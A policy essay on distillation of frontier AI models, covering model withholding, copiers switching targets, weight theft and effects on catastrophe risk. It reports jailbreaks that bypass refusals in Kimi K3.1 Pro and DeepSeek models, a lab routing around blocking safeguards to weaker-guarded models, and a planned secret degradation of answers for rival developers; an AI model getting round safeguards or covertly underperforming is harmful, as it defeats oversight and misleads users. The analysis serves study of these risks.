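A leading developer can refuse to sell its best model instead of waiting for a government to punish copying. Lagging developers then can't collect that model's answers. Anthropic has done this in part since April 2026 with its Mythos models. So far, copiers seem to have moved to the best model they could still reach.

### What a leader gives up

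| | Sell to everyone | Sell to vetted customers | Keep for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Highest | Only from approved organisations | None directly |
| Feedback | Millions of people's real tasks | A few specialised users | The company's own staff |
| Market position | Customers build their work around the model | Rivals compete for everyone else | A rival can sell the best public model |
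| What a laggard can distil | All of the model's answers | Answers that a customer leaks or resells | Only what reaches the leader's public models |

In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson explains why leading developers want to release their models widely. OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open rivals soon distil and undercut. He thinks their only way out is to sell directly to users, who are slow to leave a product once all their work is in it. Leading developers also need records of real use for reinforcement learning. Thompson cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude's output, and he thinks the need for these records is a major reason for the discount. Copiers can get the same discount by subscribing.

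Selling only to approved customers is hard in practice. When the American government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the end of the standoff as a fragile truce. Vetted access can also leak. An unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor.

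A leading developer can still benefit from a model it keeps internal by using it to speed up its own research. According to Lambert in Interconnects, leading developers also use internal-only models to write training data for the models they sell. Some of the internal models' ability therefore passes to the released models, which a lagging developer can distil.

Anthropic's policy lies between these options. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would also turn away some legitimate work. It had also planned to secretly weaken Fable's help for anyone building a rival language model, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Those requests now go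 openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

### Why no leader wants to withhold alone

Lambert wrote in February that an API is something "no leading lab will risk walking back from anytime soon", and this has held up. Anthropic kept selling its other models while it restricted Mythos Preview, and it put Fable on general sale about two months later. It delayed access to its best model but did not give up its API.

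If leading developers come to see distillation as an extreme risk, Lambert's alternative is for them to offer their best models only inside their own products. Thompson expects Anthropic to move in that direction. Restricting access this way would make copying more awkward but wouldn't end it, because anyone who pays for an app can still see its answers, and Chinese companies allegedly already buy subscriptions in bulk.

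Competition between leaders makes withholding expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equal leaders can each earn $10 billion from their best model. If both sell only older models, each earns $7 billion. If only one holds back, it earns $5 billion and loses customers to its rival, which earns an extra $3 billion from them. Whenever a best model is on sale, a laggard copies it, which costs each leader $4 billion.

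| | Leader B sells | Leader B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader A sells | A $6 billion, B $6 billion | A $9 billion, B $1 billion |
| Leader A withholds | A $1 billion, B $9 billion | A $7 billion, B $7 billion |

Both would be better off if neither sold, but each earns more by selling, regardless of what the other does. They couldn't easily agree to hold back, because that would probably break antitrust law. If copying cost each leader only $2 billion, each would earn $8 billion if both sold, so even joint withholding wouldn't pay.

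Laggards also compete for the customers a leader turns away. Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Fedasiuk also objects that if American developers made only models that nobody could distil, they would protect two or three leaders at the expense of every other developer.

### Copiers move to the next model

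Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and that all the campaigns it found targeted generally available models. Restriction therefore seems to protect the restricted model. But a company that can't open an account can't send requests, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence of whether it wanted the answers. From June, such a company could also get much of Mythos's general ability from Fable.

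Demand for Claude's answers didn't fall while Mythos was off the open market. The largest alleged campaign to collect them, Alibaba's against Opus, took place in those months.

Zhipu's alleged behaviour is more direct evidence of displacement, meaning that a copier blocked at one target turns to another. To improve its model's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers built practice challenges from public records of software flaws. When Fable's safeguards blocked them, they turned to another American company's best model and Opus 4.6. Anthropic says they did so expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The other company's model supplied most of the answers, and Opus mainly graded them. Anthropic's safeguards thus protected Fable but diverted much of the copying to a competitor's model.

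The same thing may have happened on a larger scale. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites anonymous sources with direct knowledge who say that many Chinese developers have turned to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Nobody has published a count of the requests, but the report fits the American agencies' description of software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

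Providers' rules on regional access also differ, so copiers can choose between providers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that Google allows its services to be used in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI restricts access in Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. It suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

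Withholding the best model still reduces the benefit of copying if the copier has to switch to a worse teacher. Suppose a laggard's model scores 40 on a test, the withheld model scores 80 and the best model on sale scores 65. If distillation closes half the gap to either teacher, the laggard gains 12.5 points instead of 20, or three-eighths less. If the savings shrink in proportion, the $360 million gain from copying in the earlier worked example falls to $225 million, which still makes copying well worthwhile. At a 5% chance of punishment, the penalty needed to deter the company falls from $7.2 billion to $4.5 billion.

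To remove the incentive, leading developers would have to withhold every model that could teach the laggard something useful, so one company can't do it by restricting one model. Useful teachers can include open-weight models, and even a model no stronger than the student can help in particular subjects.

### How a delay hides a leader's progress

A leader that holds a model back also hides how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between the two. In one version, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a delay L. If both firms are keeping pace with safety research, one of them can secretly switch to full speed. By the time its rival notices, it has built up

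hidden lead = L × (1 − g)

With a six-month delay and safety research at half of full speed, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed development. The rival can then speed up too, but it never catches up because both firms are now moving equally fast. A longer delay therefore makes abandoning restraint more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for a middle range of risk, both firms keep to the slower pace only if the delay is below a certain limit.

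Neither firm in this model copies the other. Gan's equation, in which a follower closes a fixed share of its gap with the leader each month, can show what a delay does to a copier. If the follower learns only from released models, then once the gap has settled

gap to the internal model = gap to the released model + L × leader's speed

Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a laggard has settled five points behind the leader's released models. If the leader starts holding each model back for six months, the laggard ends up 12 points, or about ten months, behind the leader's internal model. But it is still five points behind the model on sale, so it has as much to learn from the leader's answers as before, and its incentive to copy is no weaker.

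The real gain would be smaller than six months because researchers who change jobs take newer knowledge with them. Losing half a year of revenue and feedback could also slow the leader down. But Epoch AI expects leaders to increasingly speed up their own research by running their best models internally, which would widen the gap.

The delay would also mislead anyone who follows public scores. For its first six months, the best model on sale would stay the same while the laggard kept improving, so the public gap would shrink even though the laggard was falling further behind the leader's unreleased models.

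Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. The evaluator could report how capable a model is without publishing the model's answers, so a rival would learn about the lead but get no training data. The rival might still get a useful hint about what is possible, as developers did from OpenAI's first reasoning model.

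### How long would the setback last?

Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected that delaying or restricting the release of models like Mythos and Fable would "not really" end China's reliance on distillation, contrary to what many people in Washington predicted. He expects a temporary setback that mostly affects the independent companies, as with any loss of distillation.

Recent press coverage is more pessimistic about the Chinese companies' prospects. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says they could fall up to nine months behind, but attributes this to chip controls as well as the crackdown on distillation. Xu could still be right that such a lag would be temporary.

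Xu also suggests that a leader might keep a competitor behind by letting it distil, since a student that only imitates can't overtake its teacher. But he adds that people build the models, and hard-working people can surpass the company they copied from. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* makes the related argument that closing off access would convince authoritarian states to "build the frontier without American input".

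Tolerating distillation would make strategic sense only if a rival lost more by doing less of its own research than it gained from distilling. Even East Germany gained on balance from its espionage, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept inventing methods of their own while allegedly distilling, so the case for tolerating distillation looks weak. Xu and CEPA are more persuasive in their narrower claim that a laggard without access would put more effort into its own data and research.

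### Does blocking distillation encourage theft?

A lagging developer that can't get answers from a leader's model might try to steal the model's weights instead. Closing one route can raise demand for another, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that chip controls have done this for distillation. The title of the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) suggests a similar idea, but the report's findings concern chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation. The claim that blocking answers could lead to theft of weights is an inference, with no known case to support it.

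CNAS describes distillation as a substitute for stealing weights. American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and distillation gets around those defences because it doesn't need the weights. Restricting access to a model's answers could have the reverse effect and make stealing its weights more attractive, though not necessarily to the same degree, because theft is much harder and riskier than distillation.

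In this invented example, each figure is what remains after subtracting costs and expected punishment, and each actor chooses the more profitable method.

| Actor | Gain from distilling | Gain from theft | Choice while both are possible | Choice once distillation is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company acting alone | $240 million | −$400 million | Distils | Neither |
| A company with its government's help | $240 million | $100 million | Distils | Steals |
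| An intelligence agency | $50 million | $500 million | Steals | Steals |

Blocking distillation changes the decision to steal only for the company with government help, because theft was already worthwhile for it but distillation was better. The company acting alone would still lose by stealing, and the agency would steal either way. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many actors resemble the company with government help.

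Few developers would probably turn to stealing weights if they lost the access they need for distillation. Distillation takes people who can manage accounts, choose prompts and clean data, and many AI companies employ them. It involves no break-in, as LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, points out. Stealing weights from a well-defended company takes professional intruders or a recruited insider, and a company's engineers can't switch to that work when an account closes. They could more easily buy saved conversations from a data vendor or hire a leading developer's former employees, so those are the likelier substitutes.

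States appear to be interested in stealing models even when developers can easily distil them. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). At the time, Chinese developers were allegedly distilling on a record scale. Cilluffo was giving a judgement about priorities, not describing a particular operation, and the witnesses were arguing for more spending on counterintelligence.

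Blocked companies might ask their government to steal for them, which would move some of them into the middle row. An agency with limited staff might also give AI companies a higher priority if its country's developers started falling behind. Both are plausible and would be hard for outsiders to see.

Withholding models carries a larger risk of theft than blocking distillation, because it makes the weights more valuable to every thief. If a leader sells its best model immediately, a laggard four months behind gains four months by stealing it. If the leader holds the model back for six months, the laggard gains ten months by stealing it. Fewer people need access to an internal model, so the leader can guard it better than one it serves to customers. It needs that extra protection because the actors most likely to want the weights are also the hardest to stop.

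## How does copying change the risk of catastrophe?

Most of the known harm from copying is commercial, but copying could also change the chance of a catastrophe, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. Copying could give more people dangerous abilities, leave leading developers less time for safety work, and strengthen armed forces. It could also lower the risk by stopping any one company or country from getting too far ahead.

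### Dangerous skills in harmless data

The developer of a closed model such as Claude trains it to refuse harmful requests and, as a second safeguard, runs separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. A model trained on Claude's answers doesn't get those programs. It may not learn to refuse either, because a copier collects answers that teach useful skills, such as writing code, rather than refusals.

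Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges collected to train it barely covered them. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of transfer by training open models on harmless-looking answers from well-guarded leading models. The training closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open models and an unrestricted leading model. For example, if an open model had scored 20 on a test and the unrestricted model 70, training would have raised the open model's score to 40. The effect was larger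 when the model supplying the answers was more capable and when there was more training data.

Several of these researchers work at Anthropic, so the study isn't fully independent. They were also trying to produce the effect, whereas a company that collects coding answers is not. Student models generally improve most at the kinds of tasks in their training data. An ordinary distillation campaign probably transfers some dangerous ability but closes less than 40% of the gap.

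Kimi K3 at first seemed to show a limit to what copying can transfer. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible, because a copier can't collect answers that the teacher model's safeguards block.

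Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, at attacking three simulated company networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, so Moonshot probably got much of its model's hacking skill in some other way. Zhipu, for example, trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blocking distillation might slow the spread of hacking skill, but it wouldn't stop it.

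### Do refusals survive distillation?

A lagging developer can damage its model's safeguards by accident. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments on student models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Distillation on harmless tasks made them better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used other models to judge the answers, so the size of the effect in a full-scale model is uncertain.

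A developer can also distil refusals on purpose. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet its student became safer without refusing harmless requests. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), data written by a Qwen model improved the safety of one of DeepSeek's distilled models by 25.3%, but training on another model family's data made the student noticeably worse at reasoning in every case. A lagging developer that competes on ability has little reason to accept that loss.

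Chinese models have done badly in safety tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a CAISI test in which a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. When SaferAI, a non-profit, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

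Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals are easy to bypass. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the research group FAR.AI, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with an attack, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is just as vulnerable. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a publicly known bypass for the previous model still worked on it. K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, perhaps because an exercise on a simulated network looks like ordinary security work.

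Distillation may have contributed to these results, but they don't show that it did. Many Chinese developers have put little visible effort into safety. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025, according to Anthropic. FAR.AI also found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so weak safeguards are not limited to the companies accused of distillation.

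### Months to prepare

The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness, ban a user or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who runs them privately can remove the model's refusals. CAISI notes that this is true even of open models that resist jailbreaks well. The danger from an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on its capabilities, and much less on what it refuses to do.

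The capability gap gives defenders time to use a leading closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally capable one. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since then. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in general ability when it came out in June, but only four months behind in hacking. If copying accounts for three months of the narrowing, defenders have had three fewer months to make repairs.

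Each successful K3.1 Pro attack on AISI's simulated networks cost only about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

Chinese developers have started to take precautions. Zhipu said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first. Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But two weeks is short compared with the months defenders need, and K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5.

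Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate the defensive benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Hacking into one company also does far less harm than a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. Biological weapons are more likely to cause that many deaths, but the public evidence on how much copied models add to that risk is much thinner than the evidence on hacking.

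### When a pause no longer fits

A leader that is far enough ahead can pause to test a model or wait for safety research to catch up. Suppose a leader has a 12-month lead and plans a six-month pause. If the laggard keeps advancing at its normal pace, the leader is still six months ahead when the pause ends. If copying has cut the lead to four months, the laggard overtakes the leader during the pause and is two months ahead by the end of it. A leader that expects this will probably shorten the pause or cancel it.

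Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why time for safety research matters. In this model, development is safe as long as a developer's AI systems stay below the level of ability that it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, while other research makes the systems more capable. The developer has to be able to stop when the systems get close to the limit. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Fear of copying also makes developers more secretive, so outsiders have less chance to check their work.

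Anthropic makes a similar argument for keeping China behind. It says a close race would push companies to release models without sensible tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, from which it would benefit commercially. A longer lead would let the leader pause without falling behind, but the leader might use the time to extend its lead instead.

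Abiri instead concludes that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for a lead that lasts only months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

Copying can also make a pause easier, because a laggard that relies on the leader's answers slows down when the leader stops producing better ones. In simple terms,

longest safe pause = lead ÷ laggard's speed during the pause

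where a speed of 1 is the laggard's normal pace and "safe" means that the laggard doesn't overtake.

| Laggard | Lead | Speed during the pause | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't copy | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| Copies, but could advance as fast without it | 4 months | 1 | 4 months |
| Gets half of its progress from copying | 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months |

In the last case, the leader can finish the six-month pause before the laggard catches up, even though the lead is only four months. But a laggard that gets half of its progress from copying would have kept falling further behind without it, so copying has still shortened the lead. The laggard could also switch to copying another leader's model during the pause.

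Other leading developers are a more immediate obstacle to a pause than laggards are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another than any laggard is to them, so even if distillation ended, a company that paused alone for six months would probably lose its place to another American company first.

There is little direct evidence that copying has made a leading developer hurry. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners since April 2026, even though it believed that Chinese companies were distilling its other models on a large scale. But this only limited who could use the model and did not pause development.

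### What Chinese military papers show

Copying could also help armed forces and police. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Researchers from a unit that may belong to China's missile force distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 does. Others, at a university with roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier that they proposed using to monitor social media.

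Engineers at a state-owned electronics group used distillation to make models that recognise faces in crowds and are small enough to run inside street cameras. The teacher model was apparently Chinese, as in most of the police research Cheung found.

These papers show that people connected with the Chinese military know how to distil Western models and have tried it, but not that distillation has given China an important weapon. A program that summarises code is a modest tool, and Cheung says the role of distillation in Chinese AI is "not decisive". He points out that the papers appeared one to two years after the work, so they mostly concern models from 2023 and 2024. Current military work may be more advanced.

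Some of the papers Cheung cites are about other subjects. He cites one as an attempt to hide distillation, but its title describes a way to plant hidden flaws in federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model. At least three of his notes also seem to be mixed up. For example, the note for a claim about removing watermarks leads to a paper on classifying text with limited hardware. Any particular example is therefore worth checking against the original paper before relying on it.

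An army also doesn't need to distil a model if it can buy or download a good one. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. If DeepSeek distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the military benefits indirectly. This probably matters more than the military's own experiments, but the size of the benefit depends on how much Claude contributed to DeepSeek's models, which nobody outside DeepSeek knows.

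Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how military AI could lead to a catastrophe by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI that could locate an enemy's missiles and submarines would make a first strike more tempting, and even a false belief that the enemy had such AI could make a government more ready to launch. Cheung's examples include nothing close to that ability.

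### How copying could make the world safer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could dominate the world. A government or company with that much power might abuse it, and rivals that expected it to gain such power might attack first. They doubt that a small lead would give anyone this advantage, so copying that keeps a laggard close could prevent both dangers.

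But copying also increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe through malice or carelessness. Suppose a is the chance that one winner dominates and abuses its power, and each of n other holders of a dangerous model has a chance r of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent,

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)ⁿ

In this invented example, copying lowers a from 10% to 2% but raises the number of other holders from three to 20.

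| Risk from each holder | Total risk without copying | Total risk with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| 0.2% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

Copying makes the world more dangerous in the first row and safer in the second. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the number of holders depends much more on open release than on copying. A laggard that copies a leader and keeps its own model closed adds one holder and still limits the leader's power. If it publishes the weights, it adds everyone who can run them. Copying is therefore much easier to justify as a check on power when the laggard keeps its model closed.

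Copying can also make rivals easier to watch. Anthropic says it could follow MiniMax's campaign through to the model's launch, and it later noticed Zhipu's interest in hacking skills. The customer requests that DeepSeek allegedly relayed to Claude showed that engineers were building a tool for a Chinese city's police to compare people's movements with police records.

A leader that shut out every copier would lose this information. But copiers now know that Anthropic studies their requests and can hide more of them, and the requests reveal little about research that a laggard does on its own computers. An early warning is also useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

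If a laggard depends on answers from a leader's model, the leader has some influence over the laggard's progress. The leader could use this to slow a dangerous project, but probably only for a while, since the laggard can switch to other models and build up its own data.

### Is a lead worth racing for if a rival can steal it?

Supporters of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) argue that the first country to succeed could gain a decisive advantage. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best people at all mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that leading companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival could therefore catch up by theft, if it had the skill to use and improve what it stole. The winner would then have taken all the risks of racing without gaining a lasting lead.

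They illustrate this by assigning points to each outcome. If both states hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone would get 4 if it could count on a decisive advantage, while the other gets 0. They lower the 4 to 3 because theft, possible sabotage and other doubts make that advantage uncertain. A state then gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. The points only rank the outcomes, and a smaller reduction, to 3.5, would still leave racing the better choice.

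The argument is weaker if the rival can take only part of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention distillation as a way to remove "a substantial portion" of it. If racing produces a 12-month lead and the rival removes only a portion, the leader keeps the rest.

| Share of the lead the rival recovers | Lead that remains | Decisive if 6 months are enough? | Decisive if 9 months are needed? |
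|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| A third | 8 months | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds | 4 months | No | No |
| All | None | No | No |

Partial copying removes the reason to race only if it makes the lead too small to be decisive, and nobody knows how large a decisive lead is. Even a complete theft may not be enough, because a thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the model and may soon fall behind again. A government that took the race seriously might also protect its models much better than companies do now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better security could weaken their argument.

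Copying also supports their conclusion by making losing less terrible. In their example, a state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, but it could get 1 by racing too. If it could copy enough of the rival's progress to raise the 0 to 2, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race. Partial copying might be enough, since the state would only have to avoid being dominated, which is easier than catching up.
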